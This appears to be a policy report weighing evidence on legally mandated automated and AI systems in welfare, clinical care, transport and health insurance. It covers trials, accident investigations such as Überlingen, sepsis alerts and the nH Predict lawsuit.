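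Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. The results make a reduction that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible.

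Officers with AI again wrote better notes and treatment plans, this time without incentives to follow the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red warnings, officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in another 57.3 per cent. Experts judged 72 per cent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. They also judged 4.2 per cent of the advice to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Requiring officers to follow the advice might therefore correct many of their mistakes, but it would also compel them to act on the unsafe advice.

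Estimates of how often AI advice is unsafe depend heavily on who checks it. Penda's own staff found no unsafe output in an audit of 100 cases from the tool's first version. A panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 records from that version's use in mid-2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* by Agweyu and colleagues. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding none in an audit of 100 cases would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

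### What happened when the systems were wrong

The trials measured accuracy in different ways, so their figures cannot be ranked. The Colorado score ranked a child who later entered foster care above one who did not about 76 per cent of the time. Despite its errors, it seems to have helped, because the teams could act on information that the software lacked. In Jharkhand, even software that read every fingerprint correctly would have failed a household whose card had no Aadhaar number attached.

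| Trial | What people had to do | What remained if the system was wrong | Who bore an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand | Pass a fingerprint check to collect rations | A dealer who could not correct the identity record | Households that lost food |
| Colorado | Nothing, though managers encouraged use of the score | The team's usual discussion and records | Children left in danger, or families investigated needlessly |
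| Sweden | Accept the AI's sorting of scans | At least one radiologist for every scan | Women with missed cancers or false alarms |
| Kenya | Acknowledge red warnings | The officer's own judgement | Patients given the wrong treatment |

A fallback can be harder to design in welfare than in medicine. If a ration dealer can approve a sale without a fingerprint, a genuine customer can still get food, but a dishonest dealer can use the same exception to steal grain. Officials can also easily overlook wrongful refusals because uncollected grain can look like a saving, whereas a clinic may hear about it when a patient deteriorates.

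Fallbacks can work, however. In a review of biometric checks in Indian welfare, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar discuss their earlier trial of smartcards for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, where officials kept paying people who had no card. Leakage fell without a loss of access. The first of the review's five recommendations is to build in safeguards.

### How far the results apply to a national mandate

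The Jharkhand trial provides the most direct evidence, because the state imposed a real requirement on millions of people. The harm elsewhere would depend on how many households had already linked their identity numbers, how well the devices worked and whether shops had another way to serve people. A national government could reduce the risk to unlinked households by delaying the requirement until nearly everyone was linked. The trial can't show how requiring a diagnostic AI would affect patients, because a fingerprint check decides who may collect a benefit and gives no advice for a professional to weigh.

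The Colorado result comes from one county with a mostly white population, where teams discussed every case. It supports giving such teams a score, but not requiring them to follow it. The benefit might not be the same in a county where one overworked person makes each decision.

Sweden offers the best evidence for a national programme, provided that health authorities copy the whole arrangement: they would need to use software of similar accuracy, still have a radiologist read every scan and a second one read the riskiest, and keep counting interval cancers. The savings would not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading to remove.

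The Kenyan trials give little reason to expect that requiring clinics nationwide to install such a tool would soon make patients healthier. Penda already had regular clinical audits and electronic records, so clinics with lower standards might gain more, but they might also lack the staff to adapt the software and coach people to use it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions. A national programme would easily reach that number. If a government introduced it in random order, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint checks, it could test whether the mandate was saving lives before extending it to everyone.

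## Automatic safety devices required by law in transport

The strongest evidence that a mandate can save lives comes from devices whose actions people have almost no time to check. Stability control can brake one wheel of a skidding car before the driver knows anything is wrong. Governments have required such devices in cars, trains and airliners, and researchers can estimate the effect of some of them from crash records.

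### Electronic stability control

Stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the two differ, it brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to bring the car back on course. The US government began phasing in a requirement for stability control on new cars and light trucks in model year 2009, and all of them have had to have it since model year 2012.

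Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, studied fatal crashes for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. He found 59 car models and 54 light truck models (pickups, SUVs and vans) that had added stability control. For each, he compared up to three model years before the change with up to three after it, which left little time for other design changes. To allow for how many vehicles were on the road, he used a control group of fatal crashes that stability control was unlikely to have prevented, such as those where another vehicle hit a stationary car.

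Cars with the device had about 10 fatal rollovers for every 100 control crashes, compared with about 25 for cars without it, a reduction of 60 per cent. For light trucks, the reduction was 74 per cent. Across all fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those that killed pedestrians or cyclists, the reductions were 38 per cent for cars and 56 per cent for light trucks.

Many light trucks gained stability control at about the same time as curtain airbags, which protect people in a rollover. Kahane left 19 light-truck models and one car model out of the rollover analysis because they gained both at once. He also found no significant change in fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, in which the driver usually has not lost control. If safer drivers or better brakes explained the other results, those collisions would probably have fallen too.

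Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, extended the work to nonfatal crashes. She estimated that the device reduced single-vehicle rollovers by 47.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 16 to 67 per cent). She had to exclude about half the vehicles because police had not recorded their speed, so her study is better evidence for the direction of the effect Kahane found than for its size.

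Webb points out that she evaluated stability control itself, not the rule requiring it. NHTSA estimates that the technology saved more than 7,000 lives between 2011 and 2015, but manufacturers had been fitting it to luxury cars and expensive SUVs for years before it was mandatory. According to Kahane, most new vehicles did not offer it until model year 2010, when the phase-in had already begun. The law probably brought it to cheaper cars and pickups sooner, but neither study estimates how much sooner, or how many of the people saved would have died without the rule.

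### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not. The largest evaluation is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between the US government and carmakers. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched these records to police crash reports from 16 states.

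Vehicles with the device ran into the back of another vehicle 49 per cent less often. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 42 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36 to 47). The device has improved, from a 45.5 per cent reduction in model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 per cent in 2021 to 2023. Versions that detect pedestrians reduced collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by only 8.5 per cent. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious cases was 10 per cent, but this was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect.

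PARTS used a method similar to Kahane's, but its control group consisted of vehicles that had been hit from behind. This is a potential weakness, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause that kind of crash. Such crashes would enlarge the control group for vehicles with automatic braking and make the device look safer than it is. PARTS defends the choice by citing earlier comparisons with mileage data. The records also show whether a vehicle was built with the device, but not whether the driver had switched it off. Counting vehicles with the device switched off would tend to make it look less effective.

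Few vehicles from model year 2020 onwards lacked automatic braking, so the analysts had to correct for the lower crash rates of newer cars in general. A mandate makes this problem worse by removing the vehicles researchers need for comparison. PARTS has since published *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, which examines how results vary with drivers, roads and conditions but gives no new estimate of the overall effect.

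None of these reductions came from a US legal requirement. The law firm Bowman and Brooke notes that nearly all new light vehicles in model year 2023 already had automatic braking under a 2016 voluntary agreement. The federal rule, FMVSS 127, sets a much higher standard. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The 49 per cent figure is not an estimate of what the mandate would add.

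The automatic emergency braking rule has not yet taken full effect. Congress ordered it in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying the deadline until September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposal open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands despite the headline. NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

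The European Union has moved faster, with less demanding tests. Under its 2019 General Safety Regulation, all new cars sold since July 2024 must brake automatically for vehicles ahead. The regulation set July 2026 as the date for extending this requirement to pedestrians and cyclists. The European Commission forecast that the full package, including speed and drowsiness warnings, would save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. The first official review of the regulation is not due until July 2027.

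European drivers can turn automatic emergency braking off through a series of steps, and it comes back on when they next start the car. The US rule bans any control whose only purpose is to turn it off.

### Braking for no reason

Carmakers object that a system sensitive enough to pass the American tests will also brake when nothing is there. In one test, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, and the industry's simulations suggest the car must react within 0.35 seconds. A human driver following the car could not react that fast. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 6 mph, so that cars would not have to brake so early.

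In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA refused to allow low-speed contact with pedestrians. It calculated that allowing it would cause about 2,200 more minor injuries and one more death a year. It conceded that nobody had enough data to say how often false braking happens, and assumed that the rule would not make it more common. This assumption is the weakest part of its case, but the estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs, so false braking would have to cause much more harm to cancel them out.

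NHTSA included two tests for false braking in the rule, but accepted that these could not cover every situation. It relies on its power to investigate defects and order recalls for the rest. The industry replied that this was unfair if the standard itself caused the problem, as happened with early airbags, which inflated forcefully enough to injure people. NHTSA answered that those airbags had to inflate that hard to meet the standard, whereas no rule requires a car to brake for a shadow. Two years later, when it proposed delaying the rule, the agency asked the public for data on false braking.

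Truck drivers have reported that bridge shadows and guardrails on bends set off their automatic brakes. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints, some about trucks that had stopped completely in a traffic lane. The complaints alone do not show how often this happens.

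### Positive train control

Congress passed the US train control mandate in 2008, weeks after a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Under positive train control, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's speed and position, receives signals and speed limits by radio, and calculates the train's stopping distance. It warns the driver first and then applies the brakes. Railways missed the original 2015 deadline but had the system running on all of the roughly 57,500 required route miles by the end of 2020.

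The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, counted 154 accidents since 1969 that train control could have prevented. These accidents killed more than 300 people, about six a year. The count relies on expert judgement of individual accidents, with no control group, and assumes the equipment would have worked. The judgement is easy to believe where the cause was simple. In 2015, an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. Train control was not yet running on that stretch.

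Accident statistics could take decades to confirm the effect, because there are so few deaths a year and single crashes account for many of them. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration, which wrote the detailed rules, estimated that the mandate's costs would be about 20 times its safety benefits. Train control can therefore reduce railway deaths and still save fewer lives than the same money might have saved elsewhere.

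### The collision over Überlingen

European governments have required large airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, since 2000. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and, if two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still have to carry out the instruction themselves. In 2002, international rules were unclear about what pilots should do if an air traffic controller told them the opposite.

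On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a DHL Boeing freighter with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance technicians had switched off the main telephone line and the visual alarm that would have warned him of the conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed what happened next in their 2004 report.

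| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing descends |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, tells the Tupolev again to descend quickly |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew radio that they are descending on TCAS instructions, but the controller does not take in the message |
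| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. Following the controller was not reckless, because the aircraft's flight manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an extra aid.

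Either source of instructions could have prevented the accident if both crews had followed it. The descending Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the aircraft would have moved apart if the Tupolev had climbed. Governments had required airlines to carry the system without making sure that every crew would obey it, which on this occasion was deadlier than having no system.

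Earlier, in January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and ignored TCAS. Violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight rules, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS must stop giving that aircraft instructions to manoeuvre.

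In this case, deferring to the machine was the safety measure. TCAS had more recent information than the controller's radar, and it had coordinated its advice to both aircraft. A person who intervened, even with good intentions, could only disrupt that coordination. In the error model, the new rule is meant to stop crews from overriding the system's correct instructions, even though they will also catch fewer of its mistakes.

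The rule does not help when TCAS cannot detect the other aircraft. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing 154 people, after the jet's transponder stopped transmitting. Without that signal, TCAS could not warn either crew.

### The Washington Metro collision

Washington's Metro detected trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels interrupted the signal, so the control system treated a missing signal as a train and slowed or stopped the train behind it. At rush hour the trains normally drove themselves, with an operator on board to work the doors and brake in an emergency.

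On 22 June 2009 a train stopped near Fort Totten station on a section where faulty equipment was producing a stray signal that looked like the normal one. The control system registered the track as empty, so it signaled the next train to proceed at up to 55 mph. The second train's operator applied the emergency brake when the stopped train came into view, but too late. The collision killed her and eight passengers.

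According to the NTSB's 2010 report, the track section had been failing to detect trains since technicians replaced a part five days earlier. Most trains had enough speed to roll through to the next section, where the system detected them again. The train that stopped was moving more slowly because its operator was driving by hand.

Software in the control centre recorded the lost trains, but it produced thousands of such alarms a week and staff had learned to ignore them. Metro also knew this kind of failure could happen from 2005, when operators near Rosslyn station braked by hand to avoid hitting trains that the system had lost. Engineers then devised a better test for faulty track sections, but maintenance staff were not using it in 2009. The NTSB named that lapse, along with the equipment failure, as the probable cause.

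All the operators had the same power to stop their trains, but only those at Rosslyn caught the system's error. The operator at Fort Totten had no display to show that the track ahead was occupied and only a few seconds to see it for herself, so relying on operators to be more attentive would have been a poor remedy. The NTSB instead urged Metro to add software that would continuously check for trains that had disappeared from the system and raise an alert.

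The accident does not show that automatic control made Metro more dangerous overall. At Chatsworth nine months earlier, a human driver with no such system caused a collision that killed far more people. Metro returned to manual driving after its own collision and did not restore automatic driving on that line until December 2024. In the meantime, its operators still relied on the same kind of track circuits for their speed limits.

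### Conditions behind the successes

These devices share several features that could explain their success, although there are too few cases to prove which ones mattered. Each device has a narrow task, and engineers tested it for years before the law required it. A failure usually shows up quickly as a crash or a near miss. Somebody outside the company or agency that runs the device collects failure reports and can force a repair. Fort Totten is a partial test of this explanation, because Metro's train detection had a narrow task and decades of use behind it, but staff ignored the alarms, and federal transit officials had no legal power to set safety standards for the system.

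Systems that score people have a much broader task than braking systems. A braking system predicts whether the car will hit something in the next few seconds, while a police risk score estimates what a person may do over the following months. Police protection can also change the outcome the score predicts, and feedback is slower and less complete. A driver notices at once when the car brakes for a shadow and can complain, but a woman whose risk is scored too low may never find out.

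Some military systems have a narrow task. A Patriot battery, for example, identifies and shoots down incoming missiles, and its crew has little more time to act than a driver does. But in 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Wars offer few chances to find such errors beforehand, and unlike pedestrians, an enemy changes its behaviour to defeat the system.

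Choosing targets on the ground is even harder. Software may correctly recognise a building or vehicle without establishing who is inside or whether the law permits an attack. Film of the strike can confirm that the bomb hit the chosen place, but not that the choice was right. The evidence for that is often in territory the attacker does not control.

Governments could extend incident reporting and recall to other systems because both depend on institutions. Medical software already comes closest to having them. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls, although much hospital software falls outside its definition of a device. For police scores and military targeting, the organisation that requires the system often also runs it, holds the records and judges its performance, as Spain's interior ministry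 does with VioGén and the Pentagon does with Maven. A regulator equivalent to NHTSA would need access to these organisations' records and the power to suspend a system. Staff could work without the system during a suspension only if they had kept the necessary skills and equipment.

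## Required systems in hospitals and health insurance

For decades, hospitals have required staff to work through computers, and some have compared deaths before and after the change. There is less evidence on insurers' systems, and it comes mainly from lawsuits, billing records and complaints.

### Electronic ordering at two children's hospitals

With computerised order entry, doctors type their orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them by hand. The software can warn them about a wrong dose and sends the order straight to the pharmacy or laboratory. In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh (now UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh) introduced such a system hospital-wide in six days. The hospital says the system eliminated handwritten medication orders, so doctors could not keep using paper.

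Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied 1,942 children who came to Pittsburgh from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the order entry system was introduced, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80 per cent). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.57 per cent). At the earlier rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high under the new system (95 per cent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

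Many of these children needed drugs within minutes. Doctors had been able to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the new system accepted none until the child had arrived and been registered. *Code Pink* (The Hospitalist, 2006) adds that doctors had no working order sets (bundles of standard orders entered together), and that a nurse had to activate each order before the pharmacy could process it. At times the computer seemed to freeze. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) reports that an order that took seconds by hand took several minutes on screen. The hospital also moved its drugs to a central pharmacy, so nurses no longer had them at the bedside.

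The error model described earlier leaves out this kind of harm. Even if a doctor chose the right drug and dose, the child could still get the drug too late. Checking the software's warnings more carefully would not have helped, because the ordering process caused the delay.

Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry*, objected that the hospital had changed five things at once, including the pharmacy and staff roles. They are right that Han's study cannot isolate the effect of the software. But a hospital that has to adopt a system usually has to reorganise work around it, so the combined effect is more useful for judging a mandate. The study's more serious limits are that it covers one hospital, a small number of deaths and only five months, which included the winter. Han's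 team did compare those months with the same five months of the previous year and still found an increase in mortality.

An earlier study at the same hospital had found fewer drug injuries after the change. Managers who tracked only these injuries would have judged the new system a success.

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford introduced order-entry software from the same company, Cerner, in November 2007. *Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate* (Longhurst et al., 2010) compared about 80,000 patient discharges before the change with about 17,000 after it. The adjusted death rate fell by 20 per cent, an estimated 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 40 per cent, so the true effect could have been close to zero.

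| | Pittsburgh, 2002 | Stanford, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | All inpatients except obstetric patients |
| Deaths per 100, before and after (unadjusted) | 2.80 and 6.57 | 1.01 and 0.72 |
| Urgent drug orders | Slower, and impossible before arrival | About 20 per cent faster |
| Staffing | Doctors and nurses spent more time away from the bedside | New rapid response teams, changes to intensive care staffing, a training scheme for new nurses |

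Stanford had the advantage of starting later. Its project began in January 2006, a month after Han's article appeared, and staff spent almost two years adapting the software and learning from other children's hospitals. Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, told Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the hospital's board tracked 32 measures of the project, including deaths because of the rise in Pittsburgh. Urgent tests and drugs reached patients sooner, but harm from medication did not change significantly. Longhurst suspects that faster care explains part of the fall in deaths at Stanford, just as delay probably explains part of the rise in Pittsburgh.

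Longhurst also cautioned in Stanford Medicine (2010) that his results showed only a correlation. The rapid response teams and new staffing could have saved lives without any software. Seattle Children's Hospital, another Cerner customer, saw no change in its death rate after it introduced order entry in 2003. All three hospitals bought from Cerner, so the choice of supplier cannot explain why their results differed, though each adapted the product in its own way. According to Longhurst, the increase in Pittsburgh's death rate occurred only in the first three months, and the hospital later reversed it.

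The evidence on drug safety in adults is favourable. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a review of studies up to 2013, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Most of the studies it pooled were before-and-after comparisons, and it excluded studies of children. This and the Stanford results suggest that requiring order entry can be worthwhile if hospitals get enough time to prepare, but a short deadline makes an outcome like Pittsburgh's more likely.

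### Sepsis alerts

Many hospitals also run software that checks patients' records for early signs of sepsis and alerts staff. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 still dominate discussion of these systems, but both are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. In 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, according to a summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic released a new version in 2022.

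The 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7 per cent in relative terms. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system (Medical Xpress, 2022).

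All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Clinicians on a well-staffed shift may confirm alerts faster and also give better care overall, which would make the system look better than it is. Clinicians may also respond faster to patients who are obviously very ill, which would make it look worse.

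The Epic study measured accuracy and the TREWS study measured patient outcomes when clinicians responded promptly to alerts, so they do not contradict each other. Neither shows whether fewer patients die when a hospital introduces alerts.

SCREEN, a randomised trial published in 2025, addressed that question more directly. The trial, which Critical Care Reviews describes in detail, covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The software used a fixed rule and no machine learning. It raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs in breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It ran on every ward from the start, but its alerts were hidden at first and then shown to the wards in random order.

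About 3.2 per cent of patients in the visible-alert group died in hospital, compared with 3.1 per cent in the hidden-alert group. But after adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with visible alerts (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 23). The adjustment matters because more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the visible-alert group, 11.8 per cent of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 per cent in the other group. The adjustment was reasonable, and the researchers had planned their method in advance, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less certain than one that appears in the raw figures.

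Patients on wards with visible alerts had higher adjusted odds of needing dialysis, triggering an emergency call for cardiac arrest, and catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73 per cent of the patients who triggered them, but staff ordered a standard blood test for sepsis within 12 hours for only 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when alerts were hidden. Requiring staff to acknowledge alerts therefore does not ensure that they act on them, much as the Kenyan clinics found before they began coaching.

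Other recent studies report mixed results. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used the records of 718,000 patients at four groups of British hospitals. Three of the groups had introduced sepsis screening tools, and deaths fell significantly in two of those three after adjustment for existing trends. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, includes sepsis studies that reported fewer deaths and one that found no material effect. It also describes an evaluation of another system. Deaths fell after that system's launch, but the difference became uncertain once the researchers added a comparison group. Many earlier claims rely on before-and-after figures without a comparison group.

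Epic's newer sepsis model is more accurate than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

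The four health systems needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A national rule that set one threshold for every hospital would miss many cases at some and cause too many alarms at others. All four had also tuned the model to their own patients beforehand, so hospitals that use it without tuning may get worse results. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

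### False alarms and alert fatigue

Even an accurate model produces many false alarms when few patients have the condition. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new Epic model at three hospitals near Boston. About 3.3 per cent of hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 62 per cent of those, and wrongly flagged 12.4 per cent of the rest. For every 1,000 stays, that means:

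| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| No sepsis | 120 | 847 | 967 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Six of every seven flagged patients do not have sepsis. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each flagged patient, the false alarms take 20 hours away from the care of other patients. Staff may also start to ignore alarms, including real ones, as staff did in the Washington Metro's control centre. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. The 13 patients with sepsis whom the model did not flag are also at risk if nurses come to rely on alerts.

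The table counts each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes and can repeat an alert. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed individual predictions, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. In a simulation with eight hours of muting, the model did barely better than chance, because early false alerts muted later true ones. The hospitals in the study ran the model without showing its alerts to staff, so the study measured false alerts but not how people responded to them.

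Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital had to respond to alerts from Epic's original sepsis model. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Managers could act on those reports without waiting for data on patient deaths.

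### What staff say about pressure to comply

In June 2023 National Nurses United, a US union that campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, published a survey of 1,042 registered nurses. Of these, 24 per cent reported that an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Within that group, 31 per cent (about 7 per cent of all respondents) said they were not allowed to override it, and another 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

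In December 2024, the American Medical Association, which lobbies to reduce insurers' power to require advance approval, surveyed 1,000 practising doctors and found that 61 per cent feared insurers' use of AI was increasing refusals. The question was about insurers' software and did not measure pressure on doctors to follow the software they use themselves.

Neither set of headline figures included a response rate. Nurses who have disagreed with an algorithm's output may be more likely to answer a union's questions about algorithms, so the 24 per cent figure could be too high for the profession as a whole. A survey also cannot establish who was right in each disagreement or what happened to the patient. It can still reveal a rule that managers would not put in writing, such as an unofficial ban on overrides, which would help inspectors decide which hospitals' records to examine.

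### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns this kind of pressure. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

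Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the AI tool nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to refuse care.

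The newsletter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no power to correct a bad prediction. If they applied it to an average, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, the target would require staff to follow the system's output, whatever formal authority they had.

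The plaintiffs also allege that patients appealed only about 0.2 per cent of refusals and won about 90 per cent of those appeals. The widely quoted "90 per cent error rate" comes from this allegation, but it covers only the refusals that patients challenged. On these figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate for the other 9,980 could not be inferred from those appeals, because patients with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal. Appeals would also correct hardly any mistakes, so they could not make up for poor checking earlier on.

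UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage, calling the allegation a "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which a magistrate judge issued on 9 March, defers that dispute. Another judge had already dismissed several of the state-law claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke its contracts, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

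In March, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, and how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The company can keep the source code and underlying data private. The documents on discipline could show whether managers enforced the alleged 1 per cent target.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company introduced the contractor and the software together, the finding does not isolate the software's effect. It also does not show which refusals were wrong. No court has yet decided whether the algorithm replaced doctors, and neither the order nor the Senate finding estimates how many patients became sicker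 or died.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

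### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year test of AI-assisted approvals in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers treatments that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

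The programme is voluntary for the technology companies that run the reviews, but not for doctors who provide the listed treatments in those states. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the company review the claim after treatment, before Medicare pays. If they choose the later review, Medicare may refuse to pay for care the patient has already had, which could leave the patient with the bill, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, also from HEALTH CARE un-covered. Doctors with a strong record of approvals may eventually be exempt.

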